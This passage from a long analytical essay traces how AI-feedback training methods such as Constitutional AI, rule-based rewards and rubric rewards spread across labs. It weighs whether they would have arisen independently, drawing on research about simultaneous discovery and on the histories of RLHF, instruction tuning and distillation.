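The method depended on a strong grader. Across four sizes of model, average accuracy on the statements was 44%, 68%, 75% and 94%, so nobody could have got these results with the smaller models, whatever their reasons for trying.

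Mu and colleagues describe Constitutional AI as the most prominent earlier method of AI feedback and Sparrow as the work closest to theirs. But they object to principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" because these leave the model to decide what counts as harmful. A company with a chatbot product needs to specify which requests the chatbot should refuse and in what tone.

A developer could plausibly arrive at such rules without a constitution or any interest in supervising superhuman AI. Anyone who hires people to label safety data must write down what a good answer looks like, usually with examples, and precisely enough that different labelers give the same verdict. Those instructions already make a good prompt for a grading model.

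In *Deliberative Alignment*, from December 2024, OpenAI trained models to reason through its safety policies before answering, and used a model with access to those policies to judge the results. Several of Mu's colleagues worked on the paper. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) lists Amelia Glaese, who had been the first author of DeepMind's Sparrow paper, as the last author of the 2024 paper.

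### Rubrics spread beyond safety

By 2025, developers were using written criteria for tasks that had little to do with harm. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes reinforcement learning that combined rewards from automatic checks with a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model evaluated its own outputs. The paper's example of a task with no automatic check is writing a research report. Moonshot also had an LLM judge simulated tool-use sessions against a rubric for each task, and kept only those that met the rubric as training data.

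A rubric has to become a single number before a model can learn from it. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains AI agents to write research reports, a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. The researchers divide each score by 4 to get *s*, attach a weight *w* according to the criterion's importance, and take the weighted average:

*R*(rubric) = Σ *ws* / Σ *w*

If a report earns 4 on a criterion with weight 3 and 2 on a criterion with weight 1, its reward is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.

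Models can also train the grader. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models score the same answer against a rubric. The researchers train a smaller model to reproduce the median score for each criterion, then use it to reward the target model. Human judgments enter this process only indirectly.

Much of this newer work traces its ideas to research on grading. *Reward Engine* (2026) cites the Berkeley group's 2023 study of LLM judges and later papers that used rubrics and checklists as rewards. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) cites OpenAI's paper on rule-based rewards. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) cites the 2017 RLHF paper and Google's study of RLAIF. The OpenAI and Google papers both credit Constitutional AI, so it may have influenced this work indirectly.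 Researchers may also have adopted rubrics independently, since teachers have long used them to grade essays.

### Whether written principles were bound to come

In late 2024, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked on an online forum why no chatbot except Claude seemed to use Constitutional AI. He argued that if it worked about as well as RLHF, companies should have been "flocking to it" to save on human labor.

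The question was partly based on a mistake, since Google had already acknowledged a similar procedure and OpenAI had published its rule-based rewards. But nobody else was known to have adopted the whole method. To explain this, one participant argued that the details of Constitutional AI were "highly contingent", while the general idea was just to automate the data for post-training until people had to provide only the written document. The same person took Meta's report on its Llama 3 models to suggest that developers could largely automate the examples a chatbot imitates, but that human preference labels were still better.

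Someone replying to Wei Dai speculated that other companies were using the method secretly to avoid looking like second-rate imitators of Anthropic. The objection to this was that companies had copied RLHF openly.

Companies might also be using AI feedback without knowing it. Wei Dai quoted a *Wall Street Journal* story about 27,000 questions and answers that Meta had ordered from the data company Scale AI in early 2023. Meta's researchers noticed that many answers sounded alike or began with "as an AI language model". They caught the contractors using ChatGPT because the contractors had submitted text it wrote, but a contractor who only asks ChatGPT which of two answers is better leaves no such trace. Data labelers had the same reason to automate the job as the companies paying them, and some would have done so even if no developer had planned to use AI feedback.

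This strongly supports the first half of the middle position, that somebody would have automated the data anyway. The second half is that nobody had to write principles. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) lists a human-readable document among the main differences between Anthropic's method and other forms of RLAIF. A company that only wants cheap labels doesn't need one. It could ask a model which answer is better and train on the reply, and users would never learn what criteria the model had used. Anthropic wrote its principles down partly because it wanted people to be able to inspect the chatbot's goals.

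The record supports a narrower version of this claim. Other developers did write down criteria, but they had other places to get them from:

| System | Written criteria | Main source of the criteria | Credit to Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Multiple-choice rubrics | OpenAI's rules on content and refusals | Cited in the system card only |
| Gemini 1.0 | Passages called "constitutions" | Google's content policies | "Loosely inspired" |
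| OpenAI's rule-based rewards | True-or-false statements | Detailed policies, like those given to labelers | Most prominent earlier method |
| DeepSeek-V3 | "Constitutional inputs" | Not specified | Named as the approach used |

An AI judge working from a prompt needs instructions on what to look for, and the more a company cares about the result, the more instructions it will write. Detailed rules for AI judges therefore seem nearly as inevitable as the judges themselves. A short list of general principles that the model has to interpret is a much less obvious choice. OpenAI's researchers considered this approach in 2024 and thought it too vague for a real product.

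OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's approach. In May 2024, a year after Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI said at the time that parts of it came from documents already used for RLHF, which again suggests that labeling instructions were an independent source. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganized the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI said that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and that it was exploring ways to teach them the reasons behind the principles. Anthropic's constitution has meanwhile grown from a list of short principles into a long document that explains its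 reasons and relies heavily on Claude's judgment.

OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic's published constitution, but better models also make general principles more practical. A strong grader can apply a principle like "be considerate", whereas a weak one needs a specific instruction, such as to look for an apology. If that is why the two companies' documents have converged, the constitution's usefulness also depended partly on stronger models, and Anthropic was early to adopt a form that others would eventually have found useful. OpenAI still starts from what people intend, while Anthropic puts more weight on Claude's character. Neither document specifies exactly which text a grader reads during training.

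### What citations can and cannot prove

A citation shows that somebody on a team knew about a paper when the team wrote up its work, but not that they knew about it when they had the idea or would have been slower without it. Researchers often discover related work after starting a project, and reviewers and colleagues suggest more.

A missing citation is even weaker evidence. The main part of the GPT-4 report and the system card describe the same graders, but someone who read only the main part would conclude that OpenAI hadn't drawn on Constitutional AI, while someone who read only the system card might conclude that it had. OpenAI also withheld details of GPT-4's training method and data, citing competition and safety, so the public account may leave out other uses of AI feedback. Companies have some reason to give rivals too little credit, but they may also give a famous paper too much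 because its name is a convenient label for what they did.

People carry ideas between companies without citing them. Trevor Cai worked on DeepMind's red-teaming paper and then on GPT-4. McAleese and Glaese, from the Sparrow team, also moved to OpenAI. These moves don't establish that they brought AI feedback with them. Cai's main roles on GPT-4 were in computing efficiency and vision, and Glaese isn't listed in the GPT-4 credits. Gu, who moved from Google, could equally have brought ideas from research unrelated to oversight.

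Internal records would be much better evidence, especially the date OpenAI first used GPT-4 as a grader in training, which it has not published. If that was before late September 2022, OpenAI did not need the published version of either Sparrow or Constitutional AI. If it was in October or November, Sparrow could have influenced OpenAI, and if it was in January 2023, both could have.

GPT-4 would probably have had rule-based graders even without the Constitutional AI paper. OpenAI had the model, Sparrow was already public, and OpenAI's alignment team already planned to use models to help supervise other models. Without any oversight research, neither Sparrow nor that plan would have existed. OpenAI would still have had a strong model, a content policy and a team building model-graded tests. Those might have been enough to produce the graders, but the credits don't show how long it would have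 taken.

Google's acknowledgment is more informative because Google volunteered it and used Anthropic's distinctive term, "constitution", for a content policy it already had. Without Constitutional AI, Google might well have had a model rewrite answers to fit that policy, but it probably wouldn't have called the policy a constitution.

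## What studies of simultaneous invention show

People have made the same discoveries at the same time for centuries, and sociologists and economists have tried to measure how often this happens. Their work may help estimate how long other teams would have taken to reach AI feedback by themselves, which can't be determined from citations and job moves. If nearly every discovery has a second discoverer close behind the first, then somebody was probably close behind Anthropic too, even if they aren't named in the record.

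### The argument from lists

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Sociologists call these multiples. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both applied to patent the telephone. Brian Potter, whom (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes, gives more recent examples. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each invented the jet engine in the 1930s. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton collected more than 260 cases. He also noticed that scholars had repeatedly discovered the existence of multiples since at least the early 19th century.

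Based on this, Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished that other scientists later found independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton suggested that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

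Even an inevitable discovery can take decades. In 1781, Cavendish found that an electric current rises in proportion to the voltage. Georg Ohm published the same law in 1827, 46 years later.

A more basic flaw is that the lists only show that several people can have the same idea, as the economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*. Nobody compiled the discoveries that just one person made, so we can't calculate what share of discoveries were made by several people independently. It is also hard to decide which ideas are the same. The management researcher Michaël Bikard recalls in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* that critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being vague about this. AI feedback raises the same difficulty, since people could disagree about whether the Stanford group that used GPT-3 to reward game-playing programs had the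 same idea as Anthropic.

### How often two teams find the same thing

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966. In *Competition in Science* (1974), he reported that more than 60% had lost a discovery to another scientist at least once in their careers. Clancy instead uses their answers about current research, where 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to it. If the scientists were halfway through their projects on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. The two results are compatible, since a scientist who completes 40 projects at that risk has a 64% chance of losing at least one discovery.

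Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, have left a much better record. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the structure secret until its release, usually two to six months later. If a rival team releases the same or a very similar protein during those months, the two teams must have finished separately. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, examined about 67,000 projects from 1999 to 2017 and found that rivals beat 2.9% of them to release in this way. Counting the winners too, about 5% of projects were in such a race.

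The 2.9% is the risk of losing in the last few months of a project, equivalent to about 8% a year if those months average four. Clancy, working from an earlier draft, instead treats it as the share of proteins that more than one team discovered, and concludes that it matches Hagstrom's survey.

Hill and Stein also looked for teams that lost earlier, after collecting their data but before depositing a structure. Among the projects with usable dates, 1,778 lost at this stage and 979 lost after depositing. If that ratio holds for the whole archive, about 8% of projects lost a race in the two years or so between collecting data and release, or roughly 4% a year. This is probably too low, because teams that gave up after losing don't appear in the archive. The protein data therefore suggest more duplication than Clancy's 2–3% a year, at least for structures that somebody is already working on.

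These studies also suggest that scientists overestimate how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine having just finished a very promising project. On average, they put the chance of being scooped before publication at 27%. The true figure was about 8% even among the most comparable projects, which involved papers in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. Machine learning researchers may make the same mistake when they say that somebody else would have published an idea within months.

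Estimates from other fields depend heavily on what the researchers count. Deryc Painter and colleagues, whose study Clancy describes, looked for technical terms that first appeared in evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and reappeared in later papers. Two or more papers introduced the same term in the same year for 197 of the 3,488 terms, or 5.6%. Some of these papers probably had the same authors, so Clancy thinks 2–3% is more realistic.

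Bikard searched the biomedical literature for pairs of papers that other researchers regularly cite side by side, which suggests that those researchers credit both papers with the same discovery. He found 10,927 pairs, or about one for every 2,700 of the 29.3 million papers in PubMed, the database he used. His method is good for finding simultaneous discoveries, but it can't count them reliably because it only detects a pair if both papers have at least five citations and enough of the citing papers are available in full.

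Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office decided between them in a proceeding called an interference. The office issued 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with the 6.3 million successful applications from about the same period. Even if every case was a true duplicate, the rate would be only 0.02%.

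Another measure from the same patent office is hundreds of times higher. Examiners later cited about 14% of the patents issued between 1999 and 2007 as grounds for rejecting someone else's application as not new. Clancy estimates that at most 8% of patents were actually reinvented over the following decade. Some of the later applicants may have copied, but other inventors must have searched the records, found that someone had beaten them, and never applied.

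### Waiting for a second discoverer

None of these studies directly measures what would have happened if the first discoverer had given up. To estimate that, Clancy turns the risk of losing a race into an arrival rate, the chance per year that some other team makes the discovery, given that nobody has yet. If the arrival rate is *p* and never changes, then

P(nobody has found it after *n* years) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

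Clancy applies this to a 20-year period. The last column below gives the time until the chance of a second discovery reaches 50%.

| Arrival rate per year | Still unfound after 20 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 693 years |
| 2% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | 6.6 years |

Clancy takes from the academic studies a 2–3% chance per year that someone else will find a given idea. At that rate, more than half of all ideas would still be unfound after 20 years. If the 2–3% instead covers the whole of a two-year project, between 74% and 82% would still be unfound. Clancy thinks it quite plausible that if you erased most papers or patents from history, nobody else would reproduce the work within 20 years.

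The 10% row is Clancy's guess for an important idea. Only 12% of such ideas would still be missing after 20 years, which suggests that if one team didn't make a discovery, another usually would. The last column is more relevant to how much sooner a technique arrived. Even at 10% a year, a team that makes a discovery has an even chance of being more than six years ahead of everyone else. The arrival rate would have to be 50% a year for the typical lead to be one year.

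Clancy acknowledges that the calculation makes two doubtful assumptions, that the arrival rate stays constant and that it is the same for every idea. The second assumption can mislead badly. Suppose that a tenth of ideas have an arrival rate of 25% a year and that nobody would ever rediscover the rest. The average is still 2.5%, but after 20 years 90% of the ideas remain unfound, rather than the 60% that a uniform rate would give. Almost all of the other tenth have been rediscovered, half of them within two and a half years. To use these rates for a particular idea, one has to know which group it belongs to.

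### Ideas that look important in advance

Researchers compete more over problems that they expect to matter. Stein (2021) reports that Stein and Hill predicted how important a protein's structure would be, using only information that scientists had before they began, such as how many papers already existed on the protein and whether it occurs in humans. They found that structures with more potential attracted more competition. In Clancy's account of this work, the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

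The results of finished research support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Structures that were part of a race averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Hagstrom found that frequently cited scientists were more likely to have lost a race. Patent examiners are also more likely to cite valuable patents when they reject later applications.

Clancy concludes that if people can see in advance that an idea will be important, someone else would probably discover it if the first discoverer didn't. Most other ideas have no such backup, but that usually matters little because most of them have little effect. The exceptions are ideas whose importance becomes clear only later. Few people work on them, so if one team gives up, it may be a very long time before another tries.

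### Whether breakthroughs come in multiples

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, go further than Clancy. They conclude that breakthroughs are rare but that different people make them independently, and that science would have advanced without the people who made them.

Their evidence comes from a citation measure called the disruption index, which compares a paper with the earlier work it cites. Among later papers, let *N*ᵢ be the number that cite only the new paper, *N*ⱼ the number that cite both it and something from its reference list, and *N*ₖ the number that cite only the references. The index is

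*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ)

With 60, 20 and 20 papers in the three groups, *D* is 0.4. The highest score is 1, when every later paper cites the new paper and none cites its references. Li and colleagues argue that a high score means a paper has replaced its most-cited reference. If two high-scoring papers share the same most-cited reference, Li and colleagues treat them as two solutions to one problem, and therefore as a multiple.

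In 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick proposed a double helix for DNA, replacing an incorrect three-strand model. Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling rejected the same model that year and also proposed a double helix. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's unpublished X-ray results, so the two discoveries were not fully independent.

Li and colleagues applied the method to 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020, each with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2. The sizes of multiples had a long tail, with a few groups much larger than would be expected from random, independent events, the pattern Merton had assumed. Merton's own list, a larger historical list and the protein archive all had the same long tail.

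The long tail fits Clancy's account well, since a few problems attracting most of the competition would produce one. It supports inevitability less strongly because the historical lists contain only multiples, so even a perfect fit to them doesn't show how many breakthroughs had just one discoverer.

The index is also in dispute. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, argue that it detects changes in what people cite, which can have many causes. They were criticizing a different paper, about aging scientists, that Lin and Wu had helped write. They point out that a paper can earn a positive score of 0.33 from only three later papers, if two cite it alone and one cites it with its references. They also named the countries left unlabeled in the original chart, where Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of "disruptive" papers, at 57.5%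 and 56%, while China had 26.9%. Li and colleagues avoid the problem of small citation counts by considering only papers with at least 100 citations, but they still have to assume that citing one paper and not another means that the first has replaced the second.

The index can also miss the clearest multiples. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, give the example of the J/ψ meson, a particle that two teams discovered independently and announced in November 1974. Their papers appeared in the same journal issue and cited each other, so anyone who later cited both was citing a paper together with one of its references, which lowers the score. Both papers scored in the bottom 1%, but would have been in the top 4% without those two citations.

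Kim and colleagues looked for pairs of physics papers from the same year that later researchers had used in very similar ways. They checked 80 highly cited papers from these pairs by hand. Thirty-four reported discoveries that another team had made independently, but 30 came from authors who had spread one discovery over several papers. Researchers can use citation patterns to find candidates, but they still have to read the papers to learn whether two teams were involved.

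### Scientists cut off from each other

A better test of inevitability would be to separate two groups of scientists and see whether they make the same discoveries. Wars and political divisions have come close to doing this, and Clancy describes two cases.

During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of scientists' citations that went to the other side fell by 85%. The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of papers from before and during the war. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to the closest papers from Germany and its allies as to the closest American ones. Its similarity to the enemy's papers then fell every year until the war ended. Scientists on the two sides were moving on to different subjects instead of making the same discoveries in parallel.

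The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that worked on subjects Americans had largely neglected. When contact resumed around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. Nobody he had asked in the United States could help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems.

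These cases show that one side can miss an idea within its reach for decades, but they don't show that this is common for the most important ideas. Borjas and Doran found that the arrival of Soviet mathematics had little effect on the total number of papers or citations, perhaps because the biggest results had already crossed the Iron Curtain or mathematicians on both sides had found them. Clancy suggests checking how many of the most-cited Soviet papers had an American counterpart.

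Without contact with oversight research, the teams that were selecting training data with answer keys and majority votes in 2022 might likewise have kept refining those methods for some time.

### What kind of idea AI feedback was in 2022

The possible savings were easy to see, since Microsoft's researchers had already measured some of them in 2021. It was less obvious that a model's choice between two answers would be good enough to train a chatbot. By the summer of 2023, after the first studies comparing GPT-4's judgments with people's, anyone who trained chatbots could see the promise of AI feedback.

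The value of AI critics that help human graders, and of short lists of general principles, was harder to see in advance. OpenAI's researchers still thought such lists too vague in 2024. Both ideas are closer to the kind Clancy calls fragile.

The number of teams able to try AI feedback also grew quickly. In 2022, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Meta had large enough models of their own, and by mid-2023 university groups could try it too. The arrival rate must therefore have been much higher in late 2023 than in early 2022, which a calculation with a single constant rate would miss.

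Researchers at the leading companies also knew one another, which makes duplication more likely. In *The determinants of parallel invention*, Kang and Bekkers (2022) studied engineers from competing firms who met about every two months to develop mobile phone standards. In about one in 10,000 pairs of patent applications, the two were so similar that one was an obstacle to granting the other. The chance roughly doubled if both applications followed the same meeting, and the effect was up to twice as large if the inventors had attended in person. Some of this may be because people who go to the same meetings already work on the same problems. But it means that OpenAI or DeepMind might have been only months behind Anthropic because of shared conversations that would not have taken place in a world without oversight research.

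Base rates from slower fields may also be too low for machine learning. Structural biologists often take one or two years to turn their measurements into a finished structure, while a machine learning team can sometimes plan, run and write up an experiment in three months. If each project had the same 2.5% risk that Clancy derives from Hagstrom's survey, a team that did four three-month projects in a row would face a risk of almost 10% a year.

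Fast publication also hides duplicates. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of the structural biologists rarely or never circulated their findings before a journal published them, so rivals often finished the same work without knowing it. Machine learning researchers usually post their papers online immediately. A team developing its own version of RLAIF in December 2022 could have read Anthropic's paper, cited it and changed its plans, leaving no record that both teams had been working on the same idea. The most useful cases are therefore machine learning inventions that a second team had finished before the first one published.

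## How similar machine-learning techniques arrived

In September 2019, two teams working separately published nearly identical methods for training a model to write summaries that people like. By contrast, researchers knew how to train a small model on a larger one's answers for more than a decade before the idea became popular. Both techniques resemble AI feedback, and their histories give some idea of how long a second team usually takes to arrive at the same method.

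The wait is the time between a technique becoming feasible and its first use, and the lead is the time between that first use and the next independent one. The lead is more relevant to the counterfactual question because it suggests how long everyone else would have taken if the first team hadn't used the technique. If the arrival rate stayed constant from the day a technique became feasible, the wait and the lead would be equally long on average. A long wait followed by a short lead therefore suggests that something raised the arrival rate shortly before the first use.

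The six techniques compared here all changed where a model's training signal comes from, as AI feedback did. All six became well known, so the sample omits ideas that nobody pursued. It also omits ideas that only one team ever had, because they have no lead over a second team to measure. Machine learning papers also often cite "concurrent work", which makes short leads easy to find. The sample therefore probably makes second teams look faster than they usually are.

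### Learning what makes a good summary

Researchers used to train summarizing programs with a reward called ROUGE, which counts the word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues, based mainly at the Technical University of Darmstadt, compared ROUGE scores with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles, each rated by five crowd workers. The workers considered fewer than half of the summaries that scored well on ROUGE to be good. The group then trained a model to predict the workers' ratings and used its predictions as the reward. People rated the resulting summaries higher than those from programs trained with ROUGE.

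About two weeks later came Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. This OpenAI team did much the same with GPT-2 and 60,000 human choices, and called the Darmstadt paper concurrent work. Each labeler picked the best of four texts, and the reward model learned a score *r* for each text so that

P(labeler picks text *b*) = e^*r*(*b*) / Σ e^*r*(*i*)

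where the sum covers all four texts. With only two texts, this is the formula for the preference model in RLHF, and Böhm's group used that version. The two teams therefore shared an equation as well as an idea, but they had different motives. The Darmstadt group wanted better summaries. The OpenAI team, which included Christiano, Irving and Amodei, also hoped that AI systems would one day use language to help people supervise them.

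The Darmstadt group built its best reward model on BERT, a language model that Google had published 11 months earlier. But other researchers had been training models to predict people's scores for summaries since 2013. If the technique was already feasible then, and teams arrived at it six years apart on average, a second team would have had only about a 1.4% chance of arriving within a month of the first. Teams were almost certainly arriving at a faster rate by 2019, most likely because language models had improved.

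These reward models learned from human ratings, so they aren't examples of AI feedback. But Ziegler's team also did a trial run that was effectively RLAIF, though they didn't call it that. To find out how many labels they would need, they replaced the human labelers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The classifier always chose the most positive text. They trained a reward model on its choices, then used the reward model to train a small version of GPT-2. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, this worked nearly as well as training on the classifier's scores directly.

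In 2019, more than three years before Constitutional AI, OpenAI trained a language model on scores from a classifier that could only recognize positive writing. The team treated this just as a test of the method. When they trained another model on 5,000 human choices, people preferred its texts 77% of the time. OpenAI already had everything it needed for RLAIF except a feedback model like Anthropic's, which could apply whatever principle it was given.

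### Comparisons in place of scores

People outside alignment research were working on ways for programs to learn from human judgments well before RLHF. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) let a person train a program by rewarding or punishing its actions. The program learned to predict the person's reactions and chose the actions with the best predicted reaction. By its third game of Tetris, it was clearing more than 50 lines on average.

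At the same conference in September 2011, two European groups presented methods that learn from comparisons instead of scores. The method from Riad Akrour's group learned to rank whole strategies, while the one from Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues learned to rank the actions available at each moment. The second group later published a longer account in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They complained that numerical rewards are often arbitrary, and gave the example of a medical treatment study that had scored a patient's death as −60. It is easier to say that one outcome is better than another, as chess commentators do when they mark moves from "??" to "!!".

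Both groups could probably have done this much earlier. The standard formula for turning comparisons into scores dates from 1952, and reinforcement learning had produced a strong backgammon program by 1995. Both groups therefore waited about 16 years, and neither had a lead over the other. By December 2016, preference-based reinforcement learning was a large enough field for a 46-page review, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017), which was submitted six months before the RLHF paper appeared.

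Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in that paper that they follow the same basic approach as Akrour's later work. They extended it to deep neural networks, which had learned to play Atari games well by early 2015. *Deep TAMER* (2017) appeared three months after the RLHF paper. It extended Knox and Stone's method to deep networks and trained a program to play Atari bowling with 15 minutes of human feedback. It continued a line of research begun in 2008, so it would probably have appeared without the RLHF paper, although three months was enough time for that paper to influence it.

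RLAIF is RLHF with a model as the judge, so the history of RLHF helps show whether AI-feedback training would have arrived without alignment research. Fürnkranz and Wirth worked on learning from comparisons at the same university in Darmstadt where Böhm's group trained language systems on learned rewards, both for reasons unrelated to alignment. Someone there or elsewhere could plausibly have developed a version of RLHF, though probably on a smaller scale than OpenAI did.

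### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model to imitate good answers to many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it learns to follow new instructions. The AI researcher Leo Gao has argued in an online discussion that the idea was "very obvious for commercialization" and that several groups had it at about the same time. Gao thinks adding reinforcement learning made models better, but not dramatically. As evidence, Gao suggests comparing text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained by imitation, with its successor text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. If Gao is right, research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did little to speed up commercial AI.

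The dates mostly support the first part of this argument. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), an early version of InstructGPT went into use in January 2021, about seven months after the company began offering GPT-3 to developers. This version was trained only on human demonstrations. In April, a group led by Swaroop Mishra published a similar experiment with a much smaller model. Wei, Bosma and colleagues described Google's version, FLAN, in September in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). A large international collaboration that included Gao released another, T0, in October.

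The T0 paper, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), describes FLAN as concurrent work with a similar research question. Both teams took existing datasets, such as collections of questions and answers, and wrote several instructions for each. By coincidence, each team sorted 62 datasets into 12 kinds of task. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tests, and T0, which was about a sixteenth the size of GPT-3, matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of 11. OpenAI had not yet published its method, but its customers were already using models that followed instructions, so the other teams may have known that such models were possible.

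As with AI feedback, the benefit may have depended on having a large enough model. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved the performance of models with 68 billion or more parameters on unfamiliar tasks, but worsened that of models with eight billion or fewer. T0 worked with 11 billion parameters and a different design, so the threshold wasn't the same for every kind of model. Google had published the model underlying T0 in late 2019, and counting from then would make the wait about 15 months instead of seven.

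However, the versions that arrived together were not equally useful. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data and compared the resulting models with a baseline GPT-3 trained on OpenAI's own demonstrations. Labelers preferred the T0 version to the baseline 27% of the time, the FLAN version 30% of the time, and the full InstructGPT, which also used reinforcement learning, 73% of the time. Academic datasets contain many classification tasks and short questions, whereas nearly half of the requests from OpenAI's customers were for new text, such as stories.

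Other companies were also slow to copy the full method. Ziegler's team released its code in September 2019, but if the commenter who disputed Christiano's account of RLHF is right, no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline by the time ChatGPT came out more than three years later. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano describes RLHF as becoming "increasingly overdetermined" as it grew more valuable, meaning that others became more likely to do it anyway. That may be true, but for several years its value was apparently too small or uncertain to persuade them.

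Instruction tuning doesn't require a model to judge anything, so it is closer to having a model write examples than to RLAIF. Its history suggests that several teams can find the easy version of a technique within months, while a harder and better version remains with one group for years.

### Old ideas that waited

In 2000, Xinchuan Zeng and Tony Martinez published an early version of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In 2006, Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil used a large collection of models to label artificial data, then trained a small neural network on those labels. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean at Google gave the technique its current name and made it popular.

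The Google team trained the small model on the large one's probabilities, which they softened first. If *z* is the large model's raw score for an option and *T* is a number called the temperature, the softened probability is

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

If two options have scores of 4 and 1, the first gets a probability of 95% when *T* is 1 and 73% when *T* is 3. With the higher *T*, the small model learns that the second option was also plausible. Anthropic's researchers handled a similar problem, overconfident AI preference labels, more crudely by capping them.

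Distillation transfers one model's answers to another, whereas AI feedback transfers its judgments. People can neglect a published idea for years when they have little use for it, as they did between the 2006 paper and the 2015 paper by Hinton's team. Those nine years are not a lead, because Hinton's team credited the earlier paper. Few people had a large model worth shrinking before deep networks became popular in late 2012. Caruana returned to the idea with Jimmy Ba at the end of 2013, and a Microsoft speech recognition group used a similar method in 2014.

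Self-training is older still, with versions going back to the 1960s. In 1995, David Yarowsky used it to teach a program to distinguish the senses of a word, such as "plant" meaning a factory or a living thing. The program learned from a few labeled examples, labeled the rest itself, and then learned from the labels it was most confident about. Dong-Hyun Lee applied a simple form of this to deep networks in 2013 and called the labels the network generated pseudo-labels. In 2019, teams at Facebook and Google used self-training with hundreds of millions of images or more to improve image recognition.

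In self-training, as in AI-feedback filtering, a model selects the training examples. But it selects them based on its own confidence rather than on whether an answer meets some standard, so confident mistakes go back into the training data.

Machine translation is a closer parallel because researchers there also had to move from grading texts automatically to training on the grades. BLEU, published in 2002, scores a translation by counting the words and phrases it shares with one written by a person. Within a year, Franz Och was tuning translation systems to get higher BLEU scores. Metrics learned from human judgments took much longer to be used as rewards. Joshua Albrecht and Rebecca Hwa built one in 2007, but it was 2018 before Julia Kreutzer and colleagues trained a translation system with a reward learned from human ratings.

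Part of the reason may be that the early learned metrics were not very good. Böhm and colleagues describe a similar problem with summaries. The metrics that earlier researchers had trained on people's scores were less accurate than ROUGE unless they were also given a human-written summary, and even then they were only slightly better. A good metric doesn't always make a good reward either, because a metric has to rank texts of every quality, while a reward mainly has to distinguish the best texts from mediocre ones. Google published BLEURT, a much better translation metric based on BERT, in April 2020, and Raphael Shu and colleagues were using it as a reward by April 2021.

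These older ideas often became popular more than a decade after they first appeared, but only one to three years after whatever was still missing arrived, such as deep networks or a better metric. This supports the view that strong models were what mattered. But it is easy to identify what was missing once we know what worked. If distillation had become popular in 2009, historians would have attributed that to some development in 2008.

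### How fast labs copied reasoning models

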